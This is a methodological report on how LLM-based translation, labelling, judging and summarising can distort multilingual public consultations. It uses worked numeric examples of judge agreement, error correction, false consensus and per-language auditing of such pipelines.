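Raw agreement, by contrast, can greatly overstate consistency when most items belong to one class, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns. A judge that misses nearly every rare objection in English and Hindi will still give almost every statement the same label in both. Organisers should therefore publish kappa and the label-flip rate together, along with the share of statements in each category.

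### Consistent judges can still be wrong

A judge that files "Sit with the elders before you decide" under personal choice in every language is perfectly consistent, but it is wrong every time if the participant meant that the elders should share in the decision. Fu and Liu make this point themselves, and a follow-up published in June 2026 gives an example in which consistency and accuracy diverge.

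In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) had a model translate an item into several languages, judge each version, and then reconsider after seeing the conflicting verdicts and the reasons for them. On questions about cause and effect, this raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 85.5 to 88.6 percent and its kappa from 0.18 to 0.27. GPT-4.1 improved by similar amounts. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy peaked after three rounds. Consistency kept rising with more rounds, but the verdicts in different languages agreed more often on wrong answers.

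The reported kappa values are surprisingly low. Judges this accurate should agree more often across languages if each version of a question came with the same proposed answer and about half of those answers were right. The calculation may have measured something other than agreement on the verdict, so the improvement in kappa is more informative than the values themselves.

Newer models do much better when there is a right answer. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, gave judges multiple-choice questions in 23 languages, pairing each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Kappa was 0.95 for GPT-6.1, 0.81 for Jev and 0.63 for a Qwen model. Jev is a much cheaper model that returns probabilities instead of text. GPT-6.1 was right about 96 percent of the time. The average of 0.3 from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how the best current models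 check facts.

When the same three judges rated the quality of responses in 47 language varieties, their scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. (This figure measures agreement with people and is unrelated to the kappa of 0.3.) For summaries in ten languages, the correlations were between 0.60 and 0.65. Deciding how strongly a participant objects to something is probably more like rating quality than checking a fact, since people can reasonably disagree about it.

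None of these multilingual tests asked a judge to interpret a value statement. Fu and Liu used reading questions, maths problems, translations, summaries and dialogue, while Fu and Lu used questions with known answers. DeliberationBank included opinions, but only from the United States. On that benchmark, the best general-purpose model's scores had an average correlation of about 0.20 with people's ratings of the summaries, compared with 0.48 for DeliberationJudge. Only one person made each rating, so some of the mismatch is ordinary human variation. The result still gives organisers little reason to trust an untested judge to score opinions, even in English.

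Many researchers who use language models as judges don't check them in the languages where they use them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a literature review, found 650 papers that mention model judges, but only 33 that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three of those 33 compared the model's judgments with people's or with known answers in at least one language, which was sometimes just English. One team built a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three papers used judges in low-resource languages with no such check. The review left out papers in which models label existing texts, so it doesn't show how often researchers check the kind of sorting that consultations use.

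A check in English can miss errors found mainly in other languages. In low-resource languages, 10.5 percent of Jev's verdicts changed from right in English to wrong, while only 1.4 percent changed from wrong to right. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. Yoruba was particularly weak, with only 77.5 percent of verdicts matching the English ones, but Albanian reached 96.8 percent, so a language's resource level is only a rough guide to how closely verdicts will match. The review also cites earlier work in which GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

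Leniency of this kind would be especially harmful if organisers used a model to check their own summaries. The model might rate a summary of a Yoruba speaker's statement as complete because it failed to detect an omission. Coverage scores could then be highest in the languages the model handles worst.

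## How errors at each step change the collective result

Consultations usually publish percentages, so an error matters to readers when it changes a percentage. For any category, two rates determine how large the change is. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the pipeline finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. If a share p of a group holds a value, the pipeline reports the share q:

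q = sensitivity × p + (1 - specificity) × (1 - p)

The first part covers people who hold the value and whom the pipeline finds. The second covers people who don't hold it but whom the pipeline counts by mistake. Suppose 40 percent of the people in each of two language groups hold a value, and the pipeline has a specificity of 0.95 in both languages but a lower sensitivity in one:

| | Language A | Language B |
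|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who hold the value | 400 | 400 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| True cases found | 360 | 240 |
| People counted by mistake | 30 | 30 |
| Reported share | 39% | 27% |

The published result shows a 12-point gap between two groups that don't differ. The same rates can also hide a real gap. If 62 percent of the second group held the value, the pipeline would report 39 percent for both groups.

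A pipeline's sensitivity can fall to 0.60 without any single step failing badly. If translation keeps the meaning of 80 percent of the relevant statements, and sorting finds 75 percent of those, the pipeline finds 60 percent. According to *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026), researchers have often cited this build-up of errors as a reason to translate and summarise in a single step.

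### Recovering the true share

Organisers who know both rates can work backwards. Multiplying out the formula gives:

q = (sensitivity + specificity - 1) × p + (1 - specificity)

Subtracting the last term and dividing by the first bracket gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

The correction Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 gives (0.39 + 0.95 - 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.34 / 0.85 = 0.40 for language A and 0.22 / 0.55 = 0.40 for language B. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that judge text.

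The correction needs separate error rates for each language. If the organisers measured sensitivity only in language A and used 0.90 for both, they would get 0.22 / 0.85, or 26 percent, for language B. The false gap would grow from 12 points to 14. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case, in which model judges graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate with the two models' accuracy in the wrong order.

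The correction is also unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1. A one-point error in the reported share becomes 1.8 points when divided by 0.55, but 10 points when divided by 0.10. If the two rates add up to exactly 1, the pipeline reports the value equally often for people who hold it and people who don't, and no formula can recover the true share from the reported one.

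Even a good classifier can greatly overcount a rare value. If 20 of the 1,000 people in language A hold a value, and the pipeline finds 18 of them but adds 49 others by mistake, it reports 6.7 percent instead of 2 percent. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to search police crash reports, warns that when only about one case in a thousand is positive, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. A small mistake in the estimated specificity can also make the corrected figure negative. If the true specificity were 0.97, the pipeline would report 4.7 percent, and a correction that assumed 0.95 would give -0.3 percent.

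In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model checked a batch of an AI agent's conversations and flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Correcting that result gave an estimate of zero or less. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, but the true share may be higher. Similarly, if a model never recognises a concern that only Yoruba speakers raise, correcting its count of zero won't recover the concern.

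Error rates can also vary within a language. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the correction gives wrong results if the checked items are easier or harder than the rest. An organiser who checked only well-spelled statements would overestimate sensitivity for people who write in dialect. The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct, so it can't detect recasting that the human coders also do.

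Another method, prediction-powered inference, compares the model's labels with human labels on a sample and corrects the model's overall result by the average difference. Suppose people find the value in 80 of 200 randomly chosen statements in language B, and the model finds it in 54. The model's share is 13 points too low in the sample, so the organisers add 13 points to the 27 percent it reported for the whole group. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method gives more precise estimates than the older correction. Lee and colleagues point out that it can be biased if the value is more or less common in the sample than in the whole group. The older correction can handle that difference as long as the error rates stay the same. With a random sample from every language, the newer method seems the better choice.

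### Why more participants may not help

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which follow no pattern, from systematic ones, which consistently distort labels in one direction. Random errors shrink differences between groups. If 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of another hold a value, and a model mislabels a random 15 percent of each group, its labels will show 57 and 36 percent. The gap falls from 30 points to 21, but the value is still more common in the first group.

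Systematic errors can do more damage even when there are fewer of them. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug study in which an annotator reads patients' notes for side effects. The true effect of the drug was 1.0 on the scale they used:

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
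| Misses more side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator produced the estimate closest to the truth. A pipeline that misses more statements in one language is more like the other two annotators. *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* likewise warns that reported proportions can become more biased as the share of correctly classified documents rises. If a supplier raised sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.99 in language A only, overall accuracy would improve, but the false gap would grow from 12 points to almost 16.

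Recruiting more people reduces sampling error but not labelling error. With 1,000 participants in language B, the pipeline's estimate is 27 percent, with a margin of about 3 points. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, but the estimate is still 27 percent and still wrong. Even after correction, the precision depends on how many statements people have checked. Lee and colleagues calculate that when a model with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 reports a share of 30 percent, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 checked examples, however many other statements the model labels.

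In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31 percent of cases, more often by hiding a real difference than by producing a false one. Using 100 human labels produced fewer false differences than using 100,000 model labels. Statistical corrections also reduced false differences, but they could greatly increase the number of real ones missed.

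*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared models' labels with those of individual people in three datasets and found that error rates were mostly similar across demographic groups. In one dataset, however, the model disagreed with 38 percent of Black evaluators' labels, compared with 23 to 30 percent for other ethnic groups. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan conclude that even classifiers with systematic errors can be useful if researchers design the study carefully and correct for those errors.

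### Agreement that processing created

Many organisers look for statements that every group supports. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes a method for this, max-min agreement, which ranks statements by their support in the group that supports them least. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 40 percent in another scores 40, so it ranks below a statement with 60 percent in both.

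False consensus is agreement that appears in the result but doesn't exist among the participants. Suppose the statement "Families should have a say in career choices" becomes "Families should be listened to" in one language and "Families should be followed" in another. If 80 percent of each group agree with the version they read, the statement scores 80 percent and may rank first. But if only 30 percent of the first group would agree that families should be followed, the groups have agreed to different proposals.

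Searching through many statements adds to the problem. Participants can't vote on every statement, so the platform predicts the missing votes. The statements it ranks highest will tend to include some whose support it overestimated.

Summaries can create false consensus by leaving out objections. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that summaries represent minority opinions less well. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation*, Mahajan examined official summaries of Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy, using 5,253 records. On average, the summaries covered the submissions better than random text of the same length, but coverage was weakest for views such as criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and its oversight. Readers could therefore think the public was more comfortable with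 AI than it was.

A model that writes consensus statements may also make them too vague to disagree with. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, analyses an experiment in which the developers of Polis had Claude write statements that residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, would probably support. One was that everyone wants a safe, supportive and thriving community. The residents' own most popular statements called for better traffic flow, especially on a particular road, cheaper internet, and a rule that officials connected to a project should not vote on it. Connor says the result could be "illusions of consensus". But residents never voted on Claude's statements, and the experiment dates from 2023.

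Organisers can guard against much of this by holding a final vote. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes how Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders all voted on every final statement, so no votes had to be predicted. Native speakers had first compared the Hebrew, Arabic and English versions with each other and with the participants' original statements. Without that comparison, a final vote could miss a disagreement hidden by translation.

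### The Lucca study of moral distance

Differences between countries can also shrink when models answer moral questions themselves. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave gpt-4o-mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Each question asked for a rating, from 1 to 10, of how justifiable an action such as divorce or tax evasion is. The researchers used the official wording in each survey language and asked each question ten times. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by how many people had taken the survey in each language.

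They then calculated the moral distance between each pair of countries, once from people's answers and once from the model's. For a single question, this distance is the difference between the two countries' average answers. For example, if people in two countries average 8 and 3 on divorce, the distance is 5. If the model's answers in those countries' languages average 7.5 and 6, the model's distance is only 1.5.

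WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were generally closer together in the model's answers than in people's answers, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. Most of this narrowing came from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries. Its answers were against bribery and tax evasion in almost every language, and its answers about political violence differed more between countries than people's did.

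The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the model's skew. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people in non-WEIRD countries on the questions about sex, family and euthanasia. Another places its answers near the more permissive WEIRD averages, which fits the compression better.

Part of the compression may come from the study's design, because the prompts specified a language but no country. About 86 percent of Kenya's survey interviews were in English, so the model's score for Kenya, like its score for the United States, comes mostly from English prompts. The two scores would be similar even if the model contained a lot of information about Kenya. The study also tested only one small, older model. Above all, it examined answers the model generated, not statements people made.

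### Whether global consultations must reflect a WEIRD default

Results like these support a broader argument:

1. Language models lean toward the values of WEIRD populations.
2. They fall back on those values when they interpret what other people say.
3. The resulting errors mostly point in the same direction, so they add up.
4. No later step removes them.
5. Global consultations that rely on these models will therefore reflect a WEIRD default.

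There is good evidence of cultural skew in models' own answers, although its size depends on the questions and how researchers ask them. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* reports that when models estimated other people's values, they underestimated the moral values of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were furthest from human data in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

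It is much less clear that models use these values when they read. Their survey answers only weakly predict their behaviour in other tasks, and the best examples of recasting come from chatbots giving explanations and advice. *JuICE* (2026) found that model judges were better at spotting surface errors and factual mistakes about a culture than errors that require local knowledge to interpret. A model with this weakness could easily misread a remark about elders, but the finding doesn't show that it would favour a Western reading.

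The errors don't all skew the result in the same direction. A model that works poorly in a language may sort statements in that language almost at random, while a model given a participant's country may interpret their words to fit a traditional stereotype. In some pipelines, later steps such as participant votes or review by native speakers can catch errors.

The conclusion could still be true for a simpler reason. Suppose 100 people write in English and 100 in another language. A model finds 90 percent of the relevant statements in English and 60 percent in the other language, and puts the rest under "Other":

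| | English speakers | Other speakers | True total | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family responsibility | 30 | 70 | 100 | 69 |
| Personal choice | 70 | 30 | 100 | 81 |

Personal choice now leads because the model made more errors in one language than in the other, even though it has no bias towards personal choice. The claim that global consultations must reflect a WEIRD default is therefore too strong, but the risk is serious whenever organisers haven't measured errors separately by language.

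A common reply is that human analysts skew results too. English-speaking staff may choose the questions, write the codebook and decide which quotes to publish. Professional translators and Google Translate performed almost equally well in Pew's comparison. For 80,000 interviews in 70 languages, the realistic alternative to a model may be analysing only a small sample or interviewing people in fewer languages.

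This is a good reason to compare models with the people who would otherwise do the work, rather than with perfect analysts. But a model can repeat the same mistake in every statement it processes, while a team of coders from several countries is more likely to disagree and notice a problem. The team may lose much of that advantage if everyone uses one English codebook.

No published study seems to have measured the whole chain, from the wording of a question through translation, sorting and summarising to the final result, in several languages. Mahajan compared submissions with summaries in one country, and the study of European Parliament debates covered translation and summarising. Most other experiments test one step. Multiplying their error rates would not give a reliable total, because the experiments used different models, languages and texts, and errors at one step may make errors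 at the next more or less likely.

### When results shape the next model

A skewed result may also affect later consultations. Anthropic has already trained a model with public input, using a constitution that Americans helped write in 2023. If a developer trains a model on results that understate family responsibility, the new model may treat it as less important or less common than it is. Organisers might then use that model to interview people and sort their answers in the next round.

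Suppose a pipeline reports that 27 percent of people hold a value when 40 percent do, as in language B. If training on that figure made the next model less likely to detect the value, lowering its sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.50, the next report would show 23 percent. The drop would look like a change in public opinion, although it came entirely from the model.

Vicario and colleagues note that a model whose moral positions differ from a population's could influence public opinion. A later consultation could then accurately record a change in views that earlier models had helped cause.

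Nobody seems to have shown this loop operating across consultations. Its weakest assumption is that training a model on a consultation's results changes how the model reads other people's statements. Developers also use many other kinds of training data, which could swamp the effect. The Bowling Green experiment contained a smaller version of the loop, because Claude wrote the consensus statements from its own summaries. In those summaries, Claude reported that residents agreed about traffic but left out what they had agreed on, so the details were already missing when it wrote the statements.

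## Testing a pipeline across languages, step by step

An organiser or outside auditor can check a pipeline by giving it statements whose meaning native speakers have already established, then comparing the output in each language. This requires two sets of test statements, human coders for every language, and a limit on acceptable error, set beforehand.

### Deciding what has to survive

The auditor first needs to know how the organisers will use the result, because a pipeline may be good enough for one purpose but not for another.

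| Use of the result | What has to survive | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the topics people raised | Every common topic in each language | Coders' topics compared with the published list |
| Comparing language groups | Equal chances of a correct label | Sensitivity and specificity in each language |
| Finding proposals that all groups support | The same proposal in every version | Native speakers' comparison of the versions |
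| Quoting or answering individuals | Each person's meaning | Participants' own corrections |

Suppose the organisers of the career consultation want to report how many people in each language think the family should share in the decision. The second row then applies, so good overall accuracy is not enough. The organisers should also write a definition that settles hard cases, such as whether wanting parents' advice counts as wanting them to share in the decision.

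### Building the parallel set

The parallel set has the same statements in every language. Auditors can take them from a pilot round, with the writers' consent. They should choose statements originally written in several languages, because a consultation test that starts in English is unlikely to contain a statement like "Show *lihaz* toward elders." Multilingual tests usually start in English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) counted each language version of a test dataset separately and found that 56 percent were translated from English and 36 percent were written in the language itself.

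A model can draft the translations, but people have to check them. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three bilingual reviewers scored translated survey questions from 1 to 5. Following a guide, they judged whether each translation kept the full meaning, sounded natural, would get the same response as the original, and used the best equivalent for culturally loaded terms. For value statements, reviewers should also check that the translation is as ambiguous as the original.

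Yin (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, which tested whether models chose the better of two answers equally well in English and Chinese. A translation that corrected the worse answer would have spoiled the test, so Yin told the translating model to preserve every mistake. In a consultation test, "Ask the elders for advice, then make up your own mind" would be a poor translation of the statement about elders because it removes the ambiguity that might cause a sorting error.

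Yin also used a program to flag translations with missing text, severe shortening or large changes in their numbers. It flagged 19 of 419 items, and leaving them out did not change the results much. This check is easy to run, but it catches only crude errors.

Some statements won't translate well into every language. If the auditor drops them, the remaining set will be easier than the real consultation. The auditor should record how many statements they dropped and why, and make sure similar statements appear in the second set.

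### Original statements and their coders

The second set is a random sample of what participants wrote in their own languages, including dialect, spelling mistakes and one-word answers. *Gold vs. Translation* shows why translated material isn't enough. It compared translated English exam questions with tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. A model's score on the translated questions helped predict its score on Swedish entrance and professional exams, even after the researchers accounted for its size and general language ability. The translated score did not significantly help predict performance on questions about Swedish people and events, but those were also the only questions with open answers, which may explain part of the difference. A remark about village elders is probably more like the local questions than the exam questions.

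*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) recommends combining translated, locally adapted and native test material because each serves a different purpose. Here, the parallel set isolates the effect of language, and the originals show how the pipeline handles what people really write.

At least two native speakers should label each original before seeing the model's output, since a plausible label from the model could influence them. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) is a good example of this kind of coding. The researchers tested how seven models responded, in nine languages, to a woman whose partner was tracking her phone. Native speakers with experience in gender-based violence coded about 15 percent of the replies without knowing which model had written them or how other coders had labelled them. The researchers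 reported both the overall agreement and its range across languages.

Coders in a consultation audit should write down what they think the participant meant before they open the codebook. They also need the option to answer "no category fits", so that the audit can detect recasting caused by the codebook itself.

When coders disagree, the auditor should find out why before anyone breaks the tie. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded texts from 14 political science studies themselves and compared their labels with those of 13 models given the same codebooks. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the researchers. In one task, a clearer codebook raised agreement among the researchers from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is full agreement. If two Hindi coders disagree about the elders, the codebook may be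 unclear, or the coders may come from regions where people use the phrase differently.

Some statements will still have two reasonable readings. Nakamura and colleagues propose publishing a range to account for these. If 120 of 400 statements clearly support a share for the family, 240 clearly don't, and 40 could go either way, then support is between 30 and 40 percent. A single figure of 35 percent would hide how much the result depends on interpretation.

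Nakamura and colleagues also argue that human labels shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when a capable model disagrees with them. That is reasonable for the tasks they studied, but they did not test whether models match people equally well in different languages, which the audit has to find out. Using several models can't replace the human coders either. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models coded students' answers. The researchers accepted the 58.9 percent of cases in which all three gave identical codes, but warned that such agreement doesn't show that the codes match human judgement.

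With a third coder per language, the auditor can test whether the model can acceptably replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposed a statistical test for this, but it requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. It repeatedly draws random samples of items, replaces one of three human labels with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, disagreement may grow by no more than a tenth. If the human coders' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must stay reliably above 0.56 after the replacement.

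About 100 items are often enough for the test. The auditor should run it separately for each language, because a model can pass on the pooled labels while failing on a smaller group's labels. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since even random labels can pass when people hardly agree.

### Testing each step, then the whole chain

To measure a step's own errors, the auditor gives it input that people have already checked. For translation, native speakers compare each original with its English version. For sorting, the auditor gives the model the originals, or human translations if the pipeline works in English, and compares its labels with the coders'. For clustering, the auditor counts how often the versions of one parallel statement land in the same cluster. For summaries, native speakers mark whether each sampled view appears in full,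 in weakened form or not at all.

The whole chain needs a separate test because errors at one step can make errors at the next more likely. Suppose native coders find 100 Hindi statements that support a share for the family. The auditor then tries each combination of human and model work and counts how many of the 100 get the right label:

| | Human coders sort | Model sorts |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 100 | 85 |
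| Model translation | 88 | 65 |

If the translation and sorting errors were independent, the full pipeline would find about 75 of the 100 statements (0.88 × 0.85). It finds only 65, so the sorting model must do worse on machine translations than on human ones. The table also shows that human translation would recover 20 statements and human sorting would recover 23.

The auditor can also use the parallel set as a mock consultation with a known result, entering the English versions as one group's answers and the Hindi versions as another's. Since both groups have made the same statements, the published result should show no difference between them. If a difference appears, either the pipeline or a translation in the test set is at fault, and native speakers can find out which by reading the statements that the pipeline treated differently.

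### Counting label flips

The label-flip rate is the share of labels that change with the language. Suppose a model sorts ten parallel statements into "family" and "choice" in three languages:

| Number of statements | English | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Family | Family | Family |
| 3 | Choice | Choice | Choice |
| 2 | Family | Choice | Choice |
| 1 | Choice | Choice | Family |

Compared with English, two labels change in Hindi and three in Yoruba, so the flip rates are 20 and 30 percent. Both Hindi flips go from family to choice, which reduces the share labelled family from 60 to 40 percent. In Yoruba, one of the three flips goes from choice to family, so the share falls only to 50 percent. The Hindi total is therefore more distorted, even though Hindi has the lower flip rate.

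The auditor should count flips in each direction. McNemar's test, which Yin used for changes between right and wrong verdicts, shows whether the two directions are more uneven than chance would explain. Suppose 38 of 384 labels flip, 30 toward choice and 8 toward family. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tests.

A model may label the same sentence differently on two runs, so some flips are not caused by language. Running the English version twice gives a baseline for these flips. If 4 percent of labels change between two English runs and 14 percent change between English and Hindi, language accounts for roughly 10 points.

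Fleiss' kappa, which Fu and Liu used, combines all the languages into one figure. For each statement, the auditor calculates the share of language pairs that agree, which is 1 if all three labels match and 1/3 if one differs. In the example, seven statements score 1 and three score 1/3, for an average of 0.80. Half of the 30 labels are "family", so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 - 0.50) / (1 - 0.50) = 0.60. Kappa is useful for comparing two versions of a pipeline on the same parallel set, but it doesn't show which language is causing the disagreement.

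### Sensitivity and specificity in each language

Flip rates and kappa measure consistency. To find out whether the labels are correct, the auditor compares the model with the native coders on the original statements, one category at a time. For "family", the results might look like this once the coders have settled their disagreements:

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 384 | 384 |
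| Coders label "family" | 60 | 120 |
| Model also labels "family" | 54 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Coders choose another label | 324 | 264 |
| Model also leaves out of "family" | 308 | 251 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The model misses a quarter of the Hindi statements about family but only a tenth of the English ones. Organisers can use these rates to correct the published shares if the sample was random. They should not average the rates across categories, because a model that sorts statements about privacy and jobs perfectly could still sort those about family badly.

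### Equal views, unequal coding

Measurement invariance means that a result has the same meaning in every group. A scale that always reads two kilos too low can still rank the people in one town by weight, but its readings can't be used to compare them with people weighed on accurate scales elsewhere. Likewise, a pipeline that found 60 percent of the statements in every Hindi category and 90 percent in every English one, with few false positives, could still rank the Hindi speakers' concerns correctly, but its comparison of Hindi and English speakers would be wrong.

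Educational researchers test for one failure of invariance, called differential item functioning (DIF). *FairTree* (2026) gives the example of a test question that is harder for women than for men of equal ability. In a consultation, DIF means that people with the same views have different chances of receiving a given label.

To test for this, organisers can add a closed question about how much say the family should have, then compare people who gave the same answer. Suppose 400 people in each language answer it:

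| Closed answer | English speakers | Labelled "family" | Hindi speakers | Labelled "family" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little say | 200 | 20 (10%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Some say | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 35 (35%) |
| A lot of say | 100 | 80 (80%) | 250 | 150 (60%) |
| Total | 400 | 150 (38%) | 400 | 190 (48%) |

In two of the three rows, Hindi speakers are less likely to get the "family" label than English speakers who gave the same answer. The totals don't show this, because more Hindi speakers want the family involved and more of them receive the label. At the English rates, 64 percent of the Hindi speakers would have received it. The Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard test for DIF, combines the rows into a single odds ratio. Here it is about 2, so for people with the same closed answer, the odds of a "family" label are about twice as high in English.

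*Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) points out that DIF shows a difference but not its cause. The model may have missed what Hindi speakers wrote about family, they may have written less about it because they took its role for granted, or the closed question may mean something slightly different in Hindi. If native coders label the same statements and find the same gap, the model is probably not the cause.

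Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, made this kind of comparison using the European Commission's consultation on its AI Act. For 348 submissions, they had the free text and the same stakeholder's survey answers. The model's scores for the texts were almost identical across five runs but barely correlated with the survey answers. The mismatch was also uneven, with business associations expressing more concern in their submissions than in the survey. The researchers suggest that organisations adapt public submissions to their audience, so the survey answers can't simply be treated as the correct scores for the texts.

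A consultation has many categories to check, and Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) show how to test many items at once in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They studied translated exam questions that about 100 models had answered. They first chose anchor questions, whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages, and used them to put the languages on a common scale. Then they tested whether each remaining question had become unusually easy or hard in translation, with a correction to limit false alarms. They found that the problems were concentrated in particular questions and did not affect a whole language equally, which is a good reason to examine categories separately. However, the method can't detect a shift that affects every category in a language by the same amount, because the anchors shift too and the common scale cancels out the difference.

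A flagged category may also be harmless. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) analysed more than 42,000 school test questions and found that many words linked to DIF came from topics the tests were meant to cover. A flag therefore gives the auditor a reason to read the statements but doesn't prove bias.

### How many statements, and which languages

The number of statements needed to estimate a rate p within a given margin, with 95 percent confidence, is:

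n = 1.96² × p × (1 - p) / margin²

For a flip rate of 10 percent and a margin of 3 points, this is 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.0009, or about 384 statements per language. A margin of 5 points needs 138. The formula assumes that the statements are independent, so the auditor should take one from each participant. If the consultation has only 500 original statements in a language, a random sample of 218 gives the same precision as 384 from a very large pool.

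Measuring sensitivity takes more statements, because only the true cases count, meaning the statements that actually belong to the category. In the example, 120 of the 384 Hindi statements were about family, so the sensitivity of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 8 points. To measure a sensitivity of 0.80 within 5 points, the auditor needs 246 true cases. If a fifth of the statements belong to the category, the auditor has to code 1,230 statements.

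Most of the cost is people's time. Suppose two reviewers each spend three minutes checking a translation, two coders each spend two minutes labelling an original, and everyone earns $40 an hour:

| | 1 language | 5 languages | 70 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations to check | 384 | 1,920 | 26,880 |
| Originals to label | 384 | 1,920 | 26,880 |
| Hours of work | 64 | 320 | 4,480 |
| Cost | $2,560 | $12,800 | $179,200 |

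The invented wages and times don't cover recruiting and training coders or settling disagreements. Finding at least 140 qualified coders for 70 languages may be harder than paying them. Model fees would add little, since Skórski paid about $200 to translate more than 50,000 posts.

Organisers who can't test every language should start with those that could change the main result and those for which they plan to publish separate figures. They should add some of the languages with the least digital text, but they can't assume that models will do better in the others. In the test by Chang and colleagues, models protected the woman less often in Chinese than in Catalan, although Chinese has far more training text. The researchers chose some languages in pairs to help separate possible causes, such as Spanish and Catalan, which share a region but differ in how much text is available.

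Choosing a few of the remaining languages at random also gives some indication of how the untested ones would do. Alternatively, the auditor could screen all 70 languages with 100 parallel statements each and run the full test only on the worst. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the screening has a margin of about 6 points, so it could detect a language with a rate of 25 percent but might miss one with 14 percent. The auditor also needs to allow for the number of comparisons, because a test at the usual 5 percent level would flag three or four of the 70 languages by chance even if none had a real problem.

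### Back-translation and the participant check

Back-translation needs no native-speaking coders, and it can catch plain translation mistakes in a finished pipeline. But it can't test sorting or summarising, because nobody can recover the original statements from a result like "family responsibility, 31 percent".

Back-translation can also miss errors in the first translation. If a model has translated *lihaz* as "respect", it could recover *lihaz* from the rest of the sentence when translating back. The back-translation would then match the original, even though the sorting model received only "respect".

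A more useful test is to translate the pipeline's output into the participants' languages and ask them whether it represents them. Qualitative researchers call this member checking. A participant might see their original sentence, the category with its definition, and the line of the summary that is supposed to cover it. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), the researchers asked interviewees whether each finding reflected their experience, whether anything was inaccurate or overstated, and whether anything was missing. The organizers of a consultation can ask participants the same questions about a single statement.

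Small studies show that this is practical, though they involved a few professionals rather than thousands of strangers. For *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), the researchers used a questionnaire to ask participants to agree or disagree with each finding and add a comment, and 16 of 20 answered. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), ChatGPT paraphrased German interview excerpts in English, and four of the five interviewees later discussed the findings. They contradicted or qualified some claims and supplied new examples. A later check found several quotations credited to the wrong person, so participants don't catch every error.

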